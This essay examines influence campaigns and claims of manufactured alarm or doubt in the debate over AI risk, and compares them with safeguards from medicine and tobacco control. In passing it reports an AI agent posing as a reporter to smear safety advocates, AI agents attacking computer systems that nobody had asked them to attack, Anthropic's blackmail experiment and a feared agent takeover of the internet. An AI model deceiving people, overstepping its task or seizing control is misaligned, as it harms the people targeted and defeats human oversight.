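Deborah Rice, a toxicologist, chaired an EPA panel on deca, a flame retardant. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, accused her of a conflict of interest because she had urged Maine's legislature to phase the chemical out. In 2007, without any investigation, the EPA dismissed her and deleted her comments from the panel's report. Needleman (2008), who discloses in *The Case of Deborah Rice* that he is her friend, quotes a congressman's objection that the council had not alleged any financial interest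 and that the EPA routinely used reviewers from the chemical industry. It is fair to ask whether a reviewer has already taken a public position, but the warning sign is that the EPA was much stricter with a critic of the chemical than with the industry's own employees.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2018, people who doubted the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans, were not running advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack the scholars who worried about it. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, he added an apology. The companies also had less to lose then, because few politicians were proposing rules that threatened their profits.

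In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas (legal demands for documents) that they considered too broad and intimidating. One went to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that a man brought it to his door on 19 August. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, received two subpoenas that month, one for Encode and one for himself.

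According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure.

This explanation is plausible for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. According to *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the subpoena covered documents about Musk's role in founding the group and its contacts with him and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Calvin said none existed. The explanation is weaker for groups that had only criticised OpenAI, since agreeing with Musk is not evidence of taking his money.

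*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a judge postponed OpenAI's further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any involvement by Meta. The decision was about timing, so it doesn't show that the earlier subpoenas were improper. OpenAI's conduct is documented, but its purpose is disputed. Whatever OpenAI intended, a demand that is routine for a large company's lawyers is a serious burden for an organisation with one employee. It would help to know whether OpenAI dropped its demands once a group had denied any link to Musk. Demands about a group's lobbying or its other donors would be harder to justify.

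### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favour what it calls innovation-friendly AI policy. According to the blog post *The Influence Machine*, the PAC has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

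OpenAI says it does not fund or direct the super PAC and that Brockman gave in a personal capacity. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author believes OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation, reports that Brockman gave $25 million and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, helped set the group up. Lehane says he has no part in running it. The super PAC's ties to OpenAI's leaders are close, but they don't establish that the company funds or controls it.

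The super PAC also funds a nonprofit called Build American AI. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat. She knew about the campaign because it had tried to recruit her. *The Influence Machine* says viewers would have seen what looked like a creator's personal opinion, with no sign of who had paid for it.

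Hiding the sponsor is a strong warning sign, and Philip Morris also hid its role in its "sound science" coalition. However, the message about China does not dispute any finding about AI safety, since someone can fear Chinese AI and also believe that all advanced AI is dangerous. On this evidence, the campaign was covert advertising. It would become manufactured doubt only if the influencers also told people that the evidence of risk was weak.

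Other conduct targeted critics more directly. A website called The Wire by Acutus published 94 articles without naming any editors or owners. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that "Michael Chen", a reporter for the site who asked PauseAI to comment on "anti-AI radicalism", was an AI agent. Johnston found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used the site. Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor.

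Lorenz and Johnston also connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second had posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, from the advocacy group The Tech Oversight Project, states as settled fact that this was a false flag. But a connection to the account doesn't show that the super PAC ordered the post, or that the post was meant to discredit safety advocates.

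### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, called him correct and said the company had no plan yet. Another colleague called the account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026), and within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell". The colleagues' support is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence that they are right.

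Critics soon began attacking people who warn about AI, calling them doomers, cultists or left-wing activists. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by Model Republic, investigated who was driving these attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising the evaluator METR. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, and it funds much of the work on AI risk.

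Every line of attack became more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, two other political groups, the White House or Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. Johnston concludes that a connected group of insiders generated and amplified much of the criticism. But he also found that people with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who dismiss talk of danger as company hype.

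The analysis shows that people with an interest in avoiding regulation took a prominent part. It is weaker evidence of how large that part was, because a keyword search can exaggerate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people criticise Coxon and 500 of them have industry ties. Political insiders are more likely to know about METR or effective altruism, so 60 per cent of the people with ties might use the phrases searched for, compared with 10 per cent of the other critics. The search would find 300 people with ties and 950 without. People with ties would make up 24 per cent of the sample but only 5 per cent of the critics.

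The sudden increase is weak evidence of a campaign too. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, so honest critics would also have responded all at once. Johnston acknowledges that the attention to METR may have come from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Johnston is also a party to the dispute, since he campaigns against the AI companies and had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. That is a reason to look for his list of accounts and search terms, so that others can repeat the work.

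### The critics' case

The critics say Coxon's resignation was itself a publicity campaign. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes how the researcher Parker Thayer looked at who shared the thread in its first few minutes, when sharing matters most to X's algorithm. He found accounts belonging to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He also pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic and put money into networks that fund AI safety groups. Thayer found it suspicious that the warning came so close to the introduction of a radical AI bill. Musk called the affair a "psy op".

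Thayer and Johnston draw similar conclusions from similar evidence, but about opposing sides. The shared funding is real and worth disclosing, but people who already fear AI would naturally be the first to share a warning about it. The funders also support people who disagree with one another. When Fortune (2025) examined an earlier complaint by David Sacks about "propaganda money", it found that some groups linked to effective altruism want heavy regulation or a pause in development, while others mainly fund technical research.

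In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt, but says Coxon belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company and that his resignation was part of the movement's media strategy. If so, the news stories about a programmer who suddenly became alarmed were misleading. But Goertzel also notes that Coxon left two months before his company shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive less likely.

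Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) reports that Coxon denied working with any outside organisation, but that unnamed sources said DEY., a public relations firm for prominent AI safety figures, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had arranged interviews in advance for another well-known advocate, Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Hiring a publicist is normal for someone facing that much attention. A false denial would matter more, since it would conceal an interested party's role. Unnamed sources are not enough to establish that the denial was false, but dated booking records could settle the question.

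Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that AI safety work is a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. Each of these links can be checked, and it is reasonable to worry about people who both define a danger and police it. But the article also objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which is irrelevant to whether METR is independent or its tests are sound.

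### Paid messages from AI safety groups

AI safety groups pay for publicity too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes several programmes. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks and requires 60 per cent of their content in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

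The same questions apply here as to Build American AI: whether the audience knew who was paying, whether the sponsor dictated the conclusion, and whether the content misstated the evidence. Green, who made a paid post with ControlAI, said in a statement that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone, so the money evidently didn't buy his opinion. The fellowship's rule only sets a topic, and a fellow could meet it with videos about jobs. Build American AI did something worse, because it wanted influencers to deliver a particular message without saying who was behind it. But people who follow a fellow should also know about the 60 per cent rule, which they may not have heard of.

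Some of the content also exaggerates. At an event for the fellows, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described how his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. It reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The experiment used a fictional scenario, so the new title probably gave many people a false impression, even if the detail was accurate.

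Leading the Future's $140 million is more than a hundred times what the Future of Life Institute's programme would spend in a year. This comparison exaggerates the safety groups' financial disadvantage, because the $140 million includes pledges and election spending, and because wealthy donors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety over the past decade.

### How to measure coordination

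People coordinate when they arrange with each other, or with a common sponsor, what to say. Most methods detect only the traces of such an arrangement:

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counting posts by keyword | Which arguments became more common, and when | How common they are among all critics |
| Comparing wording | Whether posts probably share a source | Whether anyone paid the people who posted them |
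| Mapping funding and jobs | Who had the means to coordinate | Whether they did |
| Coding news reports | Which kinds of influence journalists have reported | How often they occur |
| Linking funding to texts | Whether funded groups write differently | Whether the money changed their views |
| Reading contracts and messages | Who paid, for what, and with what instructions | Whether the message is false |

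A simple way to compare wording is to split each post into overlapping runs of five words and calculate:

overlap = runs found in both posts ÷ distinct runs found in either

A 20-word post contains 16 runs of five consecutive words. If two posts of that length have a 12-word passage in common, they share 8 of their 24 distinct runs, an overlap of one third. Two people writing independently would rarely score much above zero, unless both were quoting the same headline or slogan.

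Johnston (2026) relies on similarities of this kind in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. More than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips from China. The similar wording suggests a shared script, but payment is raised only as a question in the headline. The posts opposed a measure against China, while Build American AI wanted people to worry about China, so it would be a mistake to assume that one campaign was behind both.

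The timing of influencers' posts can wrongly suggest a paid campaign. Suppose 200 influencers each have a 2 per cent chance of mentioning a bill on any given day. On an average day four will do so, and if they act independently, the chance of 14 or more is below one in 10,000. But if a news story raises each person's chance to about 7 per cent, the chance of 14 or more rises to about half. An analyst therefore has to compare the influencers with similar people who saw the same news and had no suspected sponsor.

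In a 2016 study of American opposition to climate action, the sociologist Justin Farrell linked organisations' funding to what they wrote. He used software to identify themes in 40,785 texts that 164 organisations had produced between 1993 and 2013. He then compared organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations with those that had not. The funded organisations were more likely to produce polarising texts, and their themes differed and changed differently over time. Comparing groups within the same movement gives much stronger evidence than pointing to one group's donor, but it can't rule out that the funders chose groups whose views already suited them.

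Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns by which companies bend regulation to their own interests, and looked for them in 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common patterns were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and companies breaking or stretching existing laws.

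The 27 patterns, which include retaliation against researchers and whistleblowers, are a useful list of things to investigate. The total of 249 is harder to interpret because several articles may report the same act, and journalists are more likely to write about a company that lobbies than one that doesn't. An executive who says that regulation stifles innovation may also sincerely believe it, and the claim is sometimes true. To learn whether AI companies behave unusually, researchers would have to code coverage of other industries, and of AI safety groups, by the same rules.

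A version of Farrell's study about AI would need a list of organisations on both sides, everything they published, and the date and source of each large donation. The texts are mostly public, but many of the donations are not. Build American AI, for example, is a nonprofit and, unlike a super PAC, does not have to publish its donors' names.

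## The charge that warnings about AI are manufactured

Some critics turn the tobacco comparison around and accuse AI companies of manufacturing alarm by exaggerating or spreading warnings of catastrophe to protect an interest, whether or not the danger is real. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the monitoring group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts cigarette makers' calls for more research with AI executives' announcements that their own products might wipe out civilisation. He notes that even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of disaster.

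### How companies could gain from fear

The hype argument is about sales:

1. Customers and investors pay more for a more powerful product.
2. A company that says its AI could kill everyone implies that the AI is extremely powerful.
3. The warning therefore works as advertising.

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. The timing gives him some support, since Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. But a dangerous product isn't necessarily useful, and a business may not want software known for breaking into other people's computers.

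The distraction argument is about attention:

1. Politicians and journalists can follow only a few AI problems at once.
2. Extinction is a more gripping subject than biased software.
3. Rules against present harms would cost companies money now.
4. Companies therefore benefit when people talk about extinction instead.

Kayser-Bril says European Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of an open letter on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed. She also praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly complains in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)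 that talk of extinction pushes aside present dangers such as the military use of AI.

The sequence of events fits the charge that warnings about AI are manufactured, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave officials another reason to start worrying about more powerful AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the open letter, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, and many scientists outside AI companies signed it. The EU also adopted the AI Act in 2024. A better test would measure whether news coverage and bills about present harms became rarer as warnings of extinction became more common.

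The regulatory-capture argument is about competition:

1. Safety rules impose fixed costs, such as audits.
2. Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies.
3. Frightened officials turn to the leading companies for help in writing the rules.
4. Those companies can therefore use fear to shut out rivals.

Suppose an audit costs $5 million (an invented figure). That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year, but 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Legislators can remove much of the larger company's advantage by exempting small companies. Lawfare describes provisions that apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the costs.

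### Using safety research to avoid rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make almost the opposite accusation, that companies use safety work to prevent binding rules. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and influencing future law, and argue that AI evaluations can influence future law. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to decide when voluntary safeguards should apply, but too "nascent" to write into law. More research on the tests then makes the voluntary system look more credible. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

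A company can hold both views honestly, since it can revise its own test next month while a legislature might take years. Yew and Judge also say they are not arguing that the safety methods fail. But if their account is right, companies can be expected to keep calling the science immature whenever binding law becomes likely. Anthropic has not quite done so. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. However, a company risks little by asking for a law while the president opposes new AI regulation.

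### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". His first reason is that researchers outside the companies are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

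Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led this survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading venues. The survey used four versions of the extinction question and gave each person two. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. On one version the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Quoting only the mean therefore makes the typical researcher's estimate seem more than three times as high as it is.

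The results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event a slightly altered version of that question, and their mean answer beforehand was 50.5 per cent. Grace's survey recruits people because they have published papers, so it should be much less skewed, but worried researchers may still be more willing to take part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the dangers may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

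The survey is still good evidence that concern extends beyond company employees. Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" is harder to support, because his figures do not compare the two groups. Academics also aren't always independent of the companies, as Abdalla and Abdalla's figures on research funding showed. Alexander's examples of people who left companies support his argument better. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

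Alexander's second reason is that the warnings are older than the companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. These records are strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Anthropic's products, but they do not show whether other executives are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk are not.

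Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Telling the public that your product may kill them does seem risky, since it invites bans and lawsuits. Kayser-Bril's nuclear example supports Alexander's point, because if fear were good advertising, some nuclear company would probably have tried it. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, also says that executives soften their fears when they talk to the press, whereas an advertiser would exaggerate them. But risky strategies sometimes work, so this argument is weaker than the records from 2013 and 2017.

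### Sincere warnings that suit a company

Industry can influence which warnings the public hears even if every warning is sincere, because industrial selection can work on beliefs as well as research methods. Suppose 100 researchers honestly fear AI. Fifty think nobody should build it, and the other 50 think a careful company should build it first. AI companies will mostly hire from the second group, and journalists will mostly interview people at AI companies. The public will then hear honest warnings that usually include a reason to let the company continue.

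Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related point against Alexander himself. Alexander wants to preserve the option of letting the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, to gain time to make it safe before others catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin replies that this amounts to the same thing as a nationalist plan to win the race, since both require the good side to accelerate. He criticises the policy without denying the danger. A listener can likewise believe everything a company says about the risk and still reject its conclusion about who should build the technology.

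A company can also warn of a danger and fight a law meant to reduce it. OpenAI's leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the following year an OpenAI executive argued that SB 1047 might slow progress. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that large parts of the technology industry fought the bill "with all their might". One such objection proves little, because people who fear AI can honestly think a bill is badly drafted. It would be more telling if a company objected to every binding bill with a real chance of passing. Anthropic did not do that in 2024, when it eventually said the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs.

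### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

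The financial interests behind these proposals are already known, because the people making them run the companies that would benefit or suffer. Outsiders can also check some of the evidence for the proposals. One of Amodei's two main reasons is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and the evaluator METR has published an investigation of it. The incident also weakens the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, since Shoker lists uncontrolled hacking among those problems.

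His other reason is that AI is speeding up its own development, and outsiders depend much more on the company for evidence of this. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's figures that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges and that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as a few years ago. These figures come from internal records, and writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making faster progress.

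Amodei also fears that a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. The dates are unusually specific, but he says only that the agents might be capable of a takeover, so a year without one would not prove him wrong. Evaluators would have to test the ability in a simulated network.

Amodei is vaguer about what would change his mind. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't name a test result that would lead it to stop. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so people can easily endorse it, but it is hard to enforce.

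### Whether pacing costs Anthropic anything

A costly action is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but only if the company doesn't earn the cost back. Let *C* be the cost of a safety measure, *R* what the company gains from it through publicity, trust or favourable rules, and *S* the value it places on making AI safer. A company that cares only about money will act if

R > C

and a company that also cares about safety will act if

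R + S > C

The action distinguishes the two companies only when its cost, *C*, is greater than the money it brings in, *R*. If a delay costs $1 billion and brings in $600 million (invented figures), only a company that values the extra safety at more than $400 million will accept it. If the delay brings in $1.2 billion, both companies will accept it.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. A sincere company might do less alone than it asks of everyone because its rivals could overtake it, but a purely commercial one might do the same because a rule that slows everybody may barely hurt its competitive position. Amodei says that coordinated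 pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's own delays are therefore better evidence of its motives than its proposals for other companies are.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading after the November announcement. If investors welcomed the delays, *R* may have been larger than *C*. However, the rise implies that the shares had already recovered from below $83 the previous week to about $91.50 just before the news, so the announcement may not explain all of the increase.

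Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing. The last two points are fair. Whether the proposals all benefit Anthropic depends on the details, because Karpf also says that Anthropic is winning the race, and a speed limit on only the most advanced models would let slower rivals catch up. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) complains that the companies released stronger models soon after calling for restraint. Amodei had said that pacing would not mean halting technical progress, so the releases did not break his promise, but they do suggest that the promise was easy to keep.

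Some people who warn about AI want measures that would delay Anthropic by far more than 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by many years of slower progress. This makes it hard to believe that the project is simply repeating a company script.

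| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Companies invented the danger to sell AI | Warnings close to a stock market listing, though Amodei's began in 2013 | Resemblance |
| Companies stress extinction to hide present harms | The change in European officials' language by 2023 | Resemblance |
| Companies use fear to shut out rivals | Anthropic asks for laws requiring evaluators it already admits | Documented conduct, but the purpose is disputed |
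| Companies warn of danger while resisting some binding rules | Industry opposition to SB 1047 | Documented conduct |

No known record shows that anyone intended to manufacture alarm. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed how useful the message was than agreed on it in secret. Anthropic's training schedule could provide better evidence of its motives. If the next model would not have been ready for training before January anyway, the company gave up nothing by delaying it six weeks.

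## Safeguards that held in medicine, tobacco control and environmental science

Arguments about motives, like the one over Anthropic's training schedule, can go on for years. Other fields have developed safeguards that limit manufactured doubt without having to settle what a company intended. A fair test of a safeguard is whether it has produced or protected a finding that a powerful party disliked and could not stop. Several safeguards pass this test, although companies and governments have found ways around all of them.

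### Registering trials in advance

Drug trials usually measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Researchers who see the results before deciding which outcome matters most can choose the one that looks best. With enough outcomes, even a useless drug will probably seem to help on one of them.

Trial registration makes researchers publicly name their main outcome before they know the results. A 1997 US law created the register ClinicalTrials.gov, and leading medical journals later refused to publish unregistered trials.

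In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.0005). All of the later trials had registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

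The best evidence that registration was responsible is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that as their main result, nearly half of the later trials might have reported success, not far below the earlier rate of 57 per cent.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the decline. Placebo comparisons were about as common in the later trials (64 per cent) as in the earlier ones (60 per cent), so tougher comparisons don't explain it. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less to add. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80 per cent of the trials. These changes came at about the same time as registration, so the study can't separate their effects from those of registration, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show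 that registration caused the decline.

Timing is another problem, because 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the register opened to the public. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it registered before publication, so many of these trials must have been already under way when they registered. Late registration prevents researchers from choosing the best-looking outcome only if they haven't yet seen the results.

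Cancer research provides some contrary evidence. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones, even after allowing for trial size and industry sponsorship. One possible reason is that companies registered their most promising trials early. The study also found that some features of a trial's design predicted its results whether or not the trial was registered. Registration can't correct a bad design, such as a toxicology study that uses a strain of rat insensitive to the chemical being tested.

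Researchers can also get around registration by registering late or departing from the plan. According to *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany*, only about 59 per cent of the trials in a large German sample were registered in advance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that one of the Meta election studies disclosed three dozen departures from its registered plan. Such changes may be justified, but each gives researchers a chance to avoid an unwelcome result. Readers can still compare the published paper with the plan.

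### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

Companies can also challenge a published finding by demanding the raw data. Legg and colleagues list this among industry's tactics, along with reanalysing the data to refute the finding. An honest critic might make the same request, because checking data is a normal part of science.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns air pollution. Harvard researchers tracked deaths among adults in six American cities. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin, after allowing for smoking and other differences. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on this study when it set new limits on airborne particles. Critics said the limits would cost billions of dollars and demanded the study's data.

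Harvard refused to release the records because the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The National Research Council's *The Scientific Process and the Universe of Data* (2002) describes how Douglas Dockery, one of the researchers, tested whether removing names would protect the participants' identities. To repeat the analysis, other scientists would have needed at least each person's age, sex, and place and date of death. Using only those details, Dockery quickly identified a participant from online newspaper obituaries. Harvard therefore had a good reason to keep the records private, but the critics still had no way to check them.

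Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to do it for them. The institute dates from 1980, when the EPA and the motor industry were fighting over research on exhaust fumes. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, written when he was its president, says the two sides had been producing "dueling, defensive science". They agreed to fund an independent body under these rules:

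- The EPA provides half of the core funding, and the motor industry provides the rest. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million.
- The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board. The board then appoints the scientific committees without needing the sponsors' approval.
- One committee chooses studies through open competition, and a separate committee reviews the results.
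- Sponsors help set priorities every five years, but they do not select, oversee or review studies.
- The institute publishes every result, favourable or not, with a commentary by the review committee.
- It takes no position on policy, so that nobody can read later results as a defence of an earlier position.

The institute held an international competition to choose a team to reanalyse the Six Cities data, and appointed a separate committee to review its work. The team first checked the original records of a sample of about 250 participants against the computer file the Harvard researchers had used, and found few errors. For example, the date of death was wrong in two of 250 cases, and exposure to dust at work in 14 of 249. The team also found a programming mistake that had dropped about 1 per cent of the follow-up time, including 14 deaths. None of this changed the conclusions, and the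 team reproduced the figure of 26 per cent.

The team then tried other statistical methods and examined new data to see whether the finding depended on Harvard's original choices. The finding held up, even though the body that organised the check got half its core funding from the motor industry.

An earlier endorsement is less informative. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, reported that EPA and industry officials both considered the institute's work credible and objective. The institute had completed only four of 49 projects by then, so there had been few results that could have disappointed either side.

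The reanalysis cost about $1 million and took two and a half years. The National Research Council's *Alternative Approaches to Data Access* (2002) warns that people can use a reanalysis to delay action. The EPA reduced that danger by setting the limits before the results came in. Reanalysis also needs the original researchers to cooperate, so it would not work on a company that refuses to open its files.

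Industry can also pay for a reanalysis directly, as it did with a study of diesel exhaust and lung cancer. *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer* acknowledges that people might suspect the sponsors of influencing the work. That suspicion wouldn't show that the calculations were wrong, but the Health Effects Institute's rules give readers less reason for it.

### How lawsuits opened the tobacco files

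Courts exposed research that tobacco companies had hidden, which neither registration nor reanalysis can do. In 1994 the state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the main cigarette companies, and their lawyers demanded internal documents. The companies argued that many of these were confidential because lawyers had written or received them. The court ruled that this protection does not cover communications that further a fraud, and ordered the companies to hand over tens of thousands of the documents.

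The companies settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion and agreed to keep public document depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. In November they settled with 46 other states. Smith and McDaniel (2016) say in *The Policy Dystopia Model* that the second settlement released millions more documents. It also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

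In 2006 the federal court found that the companies had broken the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law originally aimed at organised crime. It barred them from reviving the three bodies, extended their duty to publish documents and ordered them to publish corrections.

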